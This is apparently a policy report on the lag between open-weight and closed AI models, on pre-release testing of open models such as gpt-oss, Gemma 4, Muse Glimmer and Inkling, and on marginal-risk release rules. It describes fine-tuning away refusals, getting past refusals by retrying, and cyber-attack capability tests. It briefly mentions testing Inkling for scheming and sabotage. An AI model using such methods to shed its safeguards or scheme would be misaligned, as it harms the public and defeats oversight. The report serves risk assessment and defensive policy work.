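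The estimated lag depends heavily on the words "not significantly better." Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from randomly resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rises from four months to six.

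Epoch AI also measured the gap in points, which averaged 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equals almost seven months of progress. That is closer to the strict rule's result than to four months. People planning defences should probably still use four months, because preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late.

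### Why the estimates run from 2 months to 18

Hugging Face gives the lowest range for the lag, 2 to 5 months, in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), published on 30 November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Hugging Face报告* (2026) that this figure comes from a composite ranking called AI World. It also mentions a web design test on which GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat the closed Claude Fable 5, so there was no lag on that test.

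Nathan Lambert gives the highest range, writing in Interconnects in March 2026 that open models "have always been 6-18 months behind the best closed models". This is an expert's judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. He thinks benchmarks could make the lag look too short, because developers of open models tune them to public benchmarks more than closed labs do, and because those benchmarks miss many of the most impressive recent improvements in closed models.

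Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't practise on. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their own tests, yet their firm, SemiAnalysis, still prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the better tools Anthropic has built around its model, so the weights don't account for all of the difference.

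The size of the gap also depends on the test. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 practically tied OpenAI's closed Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal, scoring 88.3 to Sol's 88.8. On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. Most of these scores come from the companies selling the models. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to using any single number for the gap because it hides such differences.

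The measured gap also depends on the date, because it widens and narrows in cycles. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match an early closed model from each. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. The paper concludes that the time to catch up halves with each era. Three eras are few for a trend, though, and the result is hard to separate from the researchers' choice of models and tests. Matching an era's first closed model is also easier than matching the current best, which is usually more capable by then.

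Lambert, by contrast, expects the gap to grow. In Interconnects he argues that closed labs are moving into work such as law and healthcare, where the training data isn't on the public web, and that Chinese labs are short of computing power. So far the measurements don't clearly support either forecast. The average lag measured by Epoch AI rose from three months to four, while the cybersecurity lag measured by AISI got shorter.

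### From months to task length

Data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provide one measure of how much less an open model can do, which a lag in months doesn't show. METR gives models tasks rated by how long a skilled person needs to complete them, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found a lag of 4.4 months. Closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months. If $D$ is the doubling time and open models are $L$ months behind, the closed models' task length is larger by a factor of

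$$R=2^{L/D}=2^{4.4/5.5}=2^{0.8}\approx1.74$$

When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one can handle a task of about 7 hours. With the same doubling time, a lag of 6 months, the low end of Lambert's range, would mean the closed model can handle tasks 2.1 times as long as the open one can before becoming unreliable. A lag of 18 months, the high end, would mean tasks 9.7 times as long.

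The formula assumes that the lag stays constant, but Mozilla itself found that open models' task length doubled every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both trends continued, open models would close the gap of 0.8 doublings in about 11 months and then take the lead. That is hard to believe, because open models have followed closed ones at a fairly steady distance for years. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction, and the 4.4-month figure is best read as a description of 2026.

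### Models that fit on one graphics card

All these estimates concern the best open model, which is usually Chinese and very large. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports on an earlier Hugging Face study of the first seven months of 2026. The largest new Chinese open model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per weight, the biggest needs about 1,390 gigabytes of memory, compared with less than 20 for Muse Glimmer.

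Smaller open models are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open models that fit on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

The scores Epoch AI collected show how much a single small model's lag depends on the test. For each test, the table compares gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025, with the first closed model in Epoch AI's data that did at least as well.

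| Test | gpt-oss-20b | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 49 | o1, December 2024 (52) | 8 months |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 62% | o1-mini, September 2024 (62%) | 11 months |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions in many subjects | 74% | GPT-4o, May 2024 (74%) | 15 months |
| LMArena, users' votes between answers | 1,330 | GPT-4o, May 2024 (1,343) | 15 months |

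The larger gpt-oss-120b, which needs a data-centre processor, was about seven and a half months behind at release. Epoch AI gives it 140.8 points, and the first model above that in Epoch AI's list of record scores is o1, from December 2024. OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini, which was less than four months old at the time, suggests a shorter gap. Epoch AI puts o4-mini six points higher, but the score of gpt-oss-120b is uncertain enough that the two could be equal.

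There seems to be no newer estimate of the lag in months for models that run on consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its work on the subject that runs to the end of October 2026, has nothing on this lag after August 2025. The closest update is Mozilla's comparison of scores by hardware in September 2026. The best open model of any size was 3 points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index, the best for a single server was 10 points below, and the best for a single processor was 23 points below. That processor may be a data-centre model with much more memory than a gaming card, in which case consumer models are even further behind. The order is the same as in 2025, but converting these points into months would require knowing how fast the leaders' scores were rising.

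Which lag matters depends on the attacker. A criminal group can rent servers and run the largest open model, so the shorter lag applies to it. The longer lag applies to someone who has only a gaming computer and doesn't want a hosting company to see their requests. Such people still have many small models to choose from. According to 华尔街见闻, models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads among models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%.

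Large Chinese open models will normally gain a dangerous ability before a small model from Google, OpenAI or Meta does. This matters when a developer justifies a release by comparing it with existing open models.

### The lag in cybersecurity

A general index mixes dangerous abilities with harmless ones, so tests of specific dangerous abilities are more useful for safety. The best data is on cybersecurity. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

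AISI also tested whole attacks on simulated company networks. In one, an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending at about the level of Opus 4.5, which was almost 7 months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks, but the result is consistent with open models being further behind on long tasks. A lag of 4 to 7 months is clearly shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for most of 2025.

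The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. It rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber abilities and with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall abilities. This put the model about 4 months behind in cybersecurity and 6 months behind overall at release. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest closed American models.

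In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a longer lag, finding GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind on a cyber version of its index. That version uses about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. The lag may have grown since the summer, because closed models made a large jump in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Or the estimates may differ only because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

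An open model that is a few months behind closed flagships can still be more convenient for an attacker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing attacks. AISI got few refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro and overcame them by trying again. Open models can also cost less to use. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

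### When Astra's abilities could reach open models

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the first of its models to do so. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September.

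The table adds each published lag to the release date because most of the estimates compare when models became public.

| Estimate | Lag | Open models would match Astra in |
|---|---|---|
| 凤凰网 on Hugging Face's report | 2–5 months | November 2026 to February 2027 |
| Raschka, best open model on 3 December | 93 days | early December 2026 |
| Epoch AI, 5% rule | 4 months | January 2027 |
| Mozilla, task length | 4.4 months | mid-January 2027 |
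| AISI, cybersecurity | 4–7 months | January to April 2027 |
| Epoch AI, strict rule | 6 months | March 2027 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | March to April 2027 |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | 6–18 months | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Epoch AI, one gaming card | 6–12 months | March to September 2027 |

The two cybersecurity rows are the most relevant, and they point to the first four months of 2027. The earliest date in the table has already passed. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released in November with an overall score that closed models first reached on 1 September, but a high overall score doesn't show that it can break into well-protected systems.

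These dates could easily be wrong because they assume that open developers will catch up with Astra at their usual speed. AISI warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026, and Astra was a further jump. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which suggests that a new kind of ability can take longer than average to match. The threshold is also harder to reach than a benchmark score because a model must succeed against many real systems without help, and GLM-5.2 fell behind when attacks became long.

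Copying Astra may be difficult too. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first, which leaves rivals with fewer answers to distil. An open-model developer that matches Astra's capabilities may also decide not to publish the weights, or to sell access for some time before publishing them.

Defenders' lead time can also start before a model is released. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. Anyone it warned then had almost four weeks more than the table shows. Labs often have a finished model for much longer than that before release. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Outside defenders benefit from such a delay only if the lab tells them what it has found or lets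 them use the model.

Open models well below Astra's level can also do serious damage. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

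## How smaller models are tested before their weights are released

The simplest safety test for a language model is to send it harmful requests and count how often it refuses. The result is useful for a closed model because customers get the same model that the developer tested. But someone who downloads an open model can retrain it until it stops refusing, so its refusal rate only applies to the unmodified model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) notes that the developers of earlier open models, such as Gemma and Llama 3, had used refusals to estimate possible harms.

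Tests of gpt-oss-120b by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI show that a model's refusals reveal little about its ability. One test required long written answers about creating biological threats. The version meant for release scored zero because it always refused. After OpenAI retrained it to answer and to do better at biology, it scored above 20%, OpenAI's rough estimate of an expert's score.

Some downloadable models have had little refusal training. According to *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's model card for the largest Gemma 4 model, Google publishes Gemma 4 in finished and pre-trained versions. A pre-trained model has usually not yet been trained to refuse requests.

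Retraining can also add dangerous abilities, even when nobody intends harm. A company that makes a model better at ordinary laboratory science may also make it better at dangerous biology. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore needs to estimate what others could turn the model into. In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer tries to find out by retraining the model before release.

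### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published in August 2025, remains an unusually full public account of such a test. The researchers simulated an attacker who knows machine learning, has good equipment for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They retrained the model with OpenAI's most effective internal methods, which are probably better than what most outsiders have.

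The budget is generous, given that the whole training run for gpt-oss-120b would have cost about $4 million in rented computing, by the earlier estimate. This attacker's main limitation is a lack of expertise.

OpenAI compared the results with the "High" level in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It makes sense to test what a novice could do with a model retrained by an expert, because an expert can retrain an open-weight model and post it for anyone to use.

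The assumptions still leave some cases out. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result for others to build on. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague and should specify six things before testing: the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI clearly described the attacker's skill, infrastructure and money, but didn't say how much time the attacker has.

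OpenAI fine-tuned only the larger gpt-oss model, reasoning that it was the more capable of the two. It fine-tuned the model for biology and cybersecurity, but not for AI self-improvement, the framework's remaining category. For self-improvement, it tested the ordinary model, which it considered far from the High threshold, and it thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

### The biology results

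OpenAI used four of its own biology tests to compare the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of its closed model o3 that doesn't refuse. It also compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
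| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in experiments that are not described online | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Clearly above all three |

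gpt-oss's one-point lead over o3 means little because some of the tests have margins of error of several points. A fair reading is that gpt-oss is level with o3 on one test and below it on three.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a model weaker than o3 should also be below High. But o3 was close to the threshold. METR notes that o3 had beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using, with ProtocolQA the exception. Less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had published a safety report that treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The comparison with o3 therefore gives some reassurance that gpt-oss was below the High threshold, but not much that it was far below.

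SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, also tested the models with OpenAI. Its four tests cover pathogens, molecular biology, virology and advanced biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for this part of the study, so the tests involving an outside organisation left out two of the three open rivals.

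Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss may add a little to what open models can do in biology but doesn't significantly advance it. The strongest evidence against this conclusion comes from TroubleshootingBench, for which OpenAI had biologists with doctorates write down procedures from their own lab work that couldn't be found online. Models are therefore less likely to have memorised the answers. Even without fine-tuning, gpt-oss did significantly better on this test than all three open rivals. The conclusion is still reasonable as an average over all the tests, and OpenAI claims in the model card only that existing open models come near to matching gpt-oss on "most" of them.

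None of the biology tests measured whether people get further in a laboratory with the model's help, and a model can score well on written questions without being much use to someone with no laboratory experience. Zhang lists human uplift trials, which do measure this help, as one of the three main ways to test for misuse, along with automated tests and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous answers. An uplift trial with novices would have come closest to OpenAI's definition of High, but it would also have been slow and expensive.

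### The cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used puzzles from hacking competitions and five simulated computer networks in which an attacker must carry out a series of steps. It fine-tuned the model on 264 puzzles, mostly at high-school and college level, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3. No model, including o3, succeeded in any of the simulated networks without hints.

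Removing refusals made no difference here because the original model had never refused any of the tasks. The model failed mostly because it was bad at long tasks in general. It wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools and dropped promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for long tasks, so a little more training on hacking puzzles didn't fix these problems.

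An attacker can also just try again. If a model solves a puzzle with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$P=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a puzzle once in 200 attempts has a 6% chance of solving it within 12 attempts and an 84% chance within 367. OpenAI fitted a curve to its results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own computers, but against a live system they would probably expose the attacker.

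Of the study's results, the cybersecurity one is the least informative about newer models, because it depended on weaknesses that developers have since worked hard to remove. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, gpt-oss-120b scored 62%. A year later Muse Glimmer, with about a quarter of the parameters, scored 76%, according to Meta's Hugging Face page for the model, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. The two companies may have run the test differently, but a developer releasing a small model today can't rely on the model getting stuck in the ways gpt-oss did.

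### What the comparison leaves out

The main limit of the study is that OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the rival open ones. It compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking more or less as their developers published them. As a partial substitute, it also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1.

This probably makes gpt-oss look riskier relative to the other models than it is. If fine-tuning raised R1's scores by even a few points, gpt-oss would lose its lead of 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimate the worst case for the other models. This limitation doesn't undermine their argument that gpt-oss adds little to the risk from existing open models, but it leaves the size of the difference unknown.

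Other limits of the tests may have led OpenAI to underestimate the risk. Its training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. It gave the model basic tools, and other researchers have had better results with more elaborate ones, such as letting one agent assign tasks to others. OpenAI also didn't try putting back the hazardous texts it had filtered out of the training data. An attacker who spent longer than OpenAI's few weeks might get more capability out of gpt-oss.

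### How much outsiders could check

Before OpenAI ran the main experiments on gpt-oss, METR and other outside reviewers saw an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and records of a trial run on o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI then replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' performance and reran the test. It also added training material closer to that test and reported how the model performed with only its refusals removed.

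OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risks and that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's summary add up to eight. METR considers five of the six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth only partly implemented.

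The sixth, METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model High, is the most important. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a "holistic process", and later that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores but not the conclusion that they are below High. A developer could also easily move an undisclosed threshold when a release date is close, without outsiders noticing. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this.

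METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its text. METR says that it removed one passage at OpenAI's request, but that the approval process didn't change its conclusions. The passage was part of METR's discussion of the missing criteria and covered differences between the draft and the published study. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential, which is normal for a company, but it means readers don't know what changed on the point where METR was least satisfied.

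### Filtering the training data

A model can easily lose its refusals because training it to refuse leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing dangerous texts from its training data. If this works, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, which is harder than removing a refusal.

Besides filtering hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets. To see whether the halving had an effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which performs about as well on general tests and whose biology data had not been reduced. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing, as they had with gpt-oss. They expected it to do better than gpt-oss on the biology tests, but the two did about equally well.

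This is weak evidence against filtering. OpenAI compared two different models, and gpt-oss may have made up for the missing biology in some other way. A proper experiment would train the same model twice, once with the full data and once with half. Halving is also a mild measure, since a fact that appears in a thousand documents would still appear in about five hundred, enough for a model to learn it easily. The comparison with o4-mini also can't show what the filter for hazardous material achieved. Wallace and colleagues mention that restoring the filtered documents might make the model more dangerous.

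Web browsing is a bigger problem for filtering because a model can look up information that was removed from its training data. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in the fine-tuned biology model to the absence of refusals and the browsing tool. Filtering should work best for knowledge that is hard to find online or hard to use without background, but such knowledge is difficult to identify in trillions of words of text.

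The start-up Thinking Machines is more hopeful. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) cites research by O'Brien and colleagues as early evidence that filtering can make a model's safeguards harder to remove while leaving its other abilities intact. But the paper calls this an open question, because a model that reasons well may work out for itself what the developer removed, and dangerous knowledge may be too mixed up with ordinary science to remove cleanly.

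Developers give little detail about what they filter from training data. Google says it removed child sexual abuse material and some personal data from Gemma 4's training set, and filtered for "content quality and safety". Thinking Machines writes in its model cards that it filters partly to advance safety. Meta doesn't include filtering among the three safeguards it lists as built into Muse Glimmer during training. None of these model cards mentions removing material on biological weapons, though OpenAI says it did so for gpt-oss.

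### The record for newer models

Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the model Inkling in July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small two weeks later. Unlike Google and Meta, the company had no closed flagship to protect, because it released the weights of Inkling, which was its largest model at 975 billion parameters.

The table compares what the developers disclosed. "Not mentioned" means absent from the model card and, for Gemma 4, also from the safety section of the technical report. A developer may have done more than it described there.

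| Model | Dangerous abilities | Worst-case fine-tuning | Outside testers | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement; scores published | Yes, for biology and cybersecurity | SecureBio; METR and others reviewed the method | Applied; below High |
| Gemma 4 | No specific tests named | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Cited, without a result |
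| Muse Glimmer | Biology and chemistry, with scores; cybersecurity and loss of control inferred | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not required, but applied; "moderate or lower" |
| Inkling | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control; no scores in the card | Yes | Four organisations | Detailed framework still to come |
| Inkling-Small | Same as Inkling | Yes | Yes, but the card doesn't name them | Detailed framework still to come |

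Google's account is the least detailed. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests for content such as hate speech, harassment and instructions for causing real-world harm. It reports "minimal policy violations" and large improvements over earlier Gemma models but gives no numbers. In the only sentence about its safety framework, Google says it balances development speed with targeted testing and keeps to the framework's commitments. Google doesn't say there whether it tested Gemma 4's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or what it found.

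Meta tested Gemma 4 on questions about dangerous biology to compare it with Muse Glimmer, and provides more information than Google about how Gemma 4 does on them. Google may well have run such tests too.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
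| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Weapons-related biology (WMDP) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Weapons-related chemistry (WMDP) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Gemma 4 did better than Muse Glimmer on four of the six tests, and Kimi K3 did better than both on all of them. Meta concludes that Muse Glimmer is typical for its size and weaker than larger open models, and so is unlikely to make new threats possible. Meta also ran tests on the practical obstacles that stop real attackers, but for those tests it gives only the card's overall rating of "moderate or lower" risk.

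Meta didn't test Muse Glimmer separately for the other two dangers in its framework, cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model. It gave Muse Glimmer the same ratings as the first version of Muse Spark, reasoning that Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker. According to the announcement, as quoted in *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026), Meta had assessed the model for open release "across all relevant categories". An inference can count as an assessment, but most readers would take the phrase to mean that Meta had run tests in each category.

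The inference saves work and is often sound, because a model that is worse than another at nearly everything will probably be worse at hacking too. But Meta built Muse Glimmer to use tools and work through long tasks, the skills gpt-oss lacked in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. Testing Muse Glimmer directly would therefore have been worth the effort.

Inkling-Small also shows that a smaller model isn't always weaker than a larger one from the same company. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 77.6% for Inkling, which has more than three times as many parameters. It also did better on hard science questions. It was weaker at refusals, scoring 71.6% on FORTRESS, a set of adversarial requests, compared with Inkling's 78.0%. A developer that tested only Inkling and assumed the smaller model was safer would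 have been wrong about its refusals.

### Fine-tuning tests and outside testers after gpt-oss

Thinking Machines ran a fine-tuning study to look for Inkling's worst-case abilities, using a framework it credits to OpenAI. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions versions with suppressed refusals, which the company used to estimate what the model can do in weapons-related fields and cybersecurity without its safeguards. The company concludes that Inkling adds no material risk beyond that of existing open models. Readers can't check this conclusion from the card, which doesn't describe the assumed attacker or budget or give scores for the versions with suppressed refusals.

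Google tested Gemma 4 "without safety filters", meaning that no separate program screened the questions and answers, though the model's own refusals were still in place. For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Muse Glimmer with filters on its inputs and outputs. This is a sensible way to test a finished product, but people who run the model on their own computers can leave the filters out, and the test doesn't cover that case.

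Meta's model card doesn't mention worst-case fine-tuning, but it refers readers to a separate report for more detail on its evaluations, so the omission isn't good evidence that Meta skipped the test. A company might also prefer not to publicize such a test. OpenAI, for example, published only a high-level description of its own and withheld the retrained weights to avoid helping attackers.

Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations access to Inkling before releasing it. Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break its own rules. Handshake AI tested how it treats vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons-related fields and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Four is a good number for a young company, but only FAR.AI covered the risks examined in OpenAI's fine-tuning study.

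The same company also held back the weights of Inkling-Small until it had tested them. It previewed the model on the day it released Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the weights would follow after testing, and they came out 15 days later. The safety section of the Inkling-Small card is nearly identical to Inkling's. The results may have been similar, but outsiders can't tell without scores.

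Thinking Machines recommends opening models in stages. The developer would first let a limited group use the model on its servers, then let people fine-tune it there, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports release. Hosted fine-tuning lets the developer see how retraining changes the model while it can still shut off access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so the recommendation also suits its business. It did not use Tinker for a public trial of Inkling before releasing the weights, since fine-tuning and the weights became available to the public on the same day.

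### Compared with the flagships

OpenAI ran many of the same tests on gpt-oss as on its best closed models. It took the cybersecurity tests from its o3 report, then repeated the professional-level puzzles and the simulated-network tests on the fine-tuned model. Its reports on the open and closed models differ mostly in what OpenAI can promise about safeguards. It calls the gpt-oss report a model card rather than a system card because other companies will build the systems around the model and decide on their safeguards.

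At Meta the difference is larger. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) has separate parts on catastrophic risks, robustness, the model's behaviour, content safety, governance and security. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, a later report on a variant of the model, shows that Muse Spark refused 99.6% of requests in a test of severe cyber misuse, alongside figures for three rival models. Muse Glimmer's card covers its dangerous abilities in a few paragraphs and a table of biology and chemistry scores, and refers readers to the Muse Spark report for the methods.

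Muse Glimmer falls outside the definition of "Frontier AI" in Meta's framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, and Meta says it assessed Muse Glimmer only "as a matter of prudence". A rule based on general ability is practical, since a company can't fully test every small model. But the rule doesn't consider whether the weights are public. Meta could still add safeguards to Muse Spark after launch, but not to the copies of Muse Glimmer that people have downloaded.

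Applying a flagship's rating to an open model can also understate the risk if the rating depends on safeguards that the open model lacks. Meta released Muse Spark on the grounds that its safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) likewise rates the risk remaining after safeguards as "moderate or lower". Some of these safeguards run on Meta's servers, so Muse Glimmer doesn't have them when it runs on a laptop. Meta's inference about cyberattacks and loss of control works only if the ratings for the first Muse Spark describe the model without its safeguards, and the Muse Glimmer card doesn't make clear whether they do.

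Google makes the strongest claim of equal treatment, writing that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models". If these include the tests for dangerous abilities under Google's framework, Gemma 4 has been tested much more than its documents show. But the model card doesn't list the evaluations, and the ones it describes are about harmful content. On its product page, *Gemma 4*, Google DeepMind also promises the same "infrastructure security protocols" as for its closed models. Those protect customers against things like tampering and have little to do with what an attacker could do with the weights. Even identical tests would not be enough for an open model, because Google can design tests for Gemini on the assumption that it will stay in control of the model.

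Thinking Machines has no closed flagship, but that didn't lead it to publish more. Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than he has come to expect from American labs. The company did do more outside testing than Google or Meta describe for their small models. On 31 July 2026, a day after releasing the weights of Inkling-Small, it published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains its reasoning at length. In the essay, the company admits that it has no complete standard for deciding when to release a model, and promises a framework with criteria for stopping.

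## Judging a release by the risk it adds to existing open models

A developer needs a rule for deciding from a model's test scores whether to publish its weights. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Meta have all justified their open releases at least partly by arguing that other open models already offer about as much dangerous ability, so one more changes little.

### Two rules for publishing weights

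The argument depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing models and tools. Let $s$ be a new model's score on a test of dangerous ability after worst-case fine-tuning, and let $B$ be the highest score of any open model already available. Under a marginal-risk rule, the developer may publish the weights if

$$s-B\le\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest increase it will accept. The alternative is an absolute threshold, a fixed level of dangerous ability $L$ that bars release whatever others have released. The developer may then publish only if

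$$s\le L$$

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a rule of the absolute kind. They would sort AI systems into three tiers by capability, autonomy, field of application, and use and safety record. Each system would go into the highest tier that any of these criteria indicates. Simple models for teaching could have open weights, but nobody could publish the weights of a top-tier model. An independent body would set the tiers, since developers that classify their own models face no outside check.

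The result of the marginal-risk rule depends heavily on which models the baseline includes. Suppose the best open model scores 40 and the best closed model scores 55. If the baseline includes closed models, a new open model that scores 55 counts as adding no risk. But its release would give everyone an ability that was previously available only through a service that can monitor users and close their accounts. A developer that wants to know what an open release adds should therefore compare it mainly with other open models.

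A comparison can also work as an absolute threshold if its baseline is fixed. For the High level in biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, so new open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot don't change the baseline.

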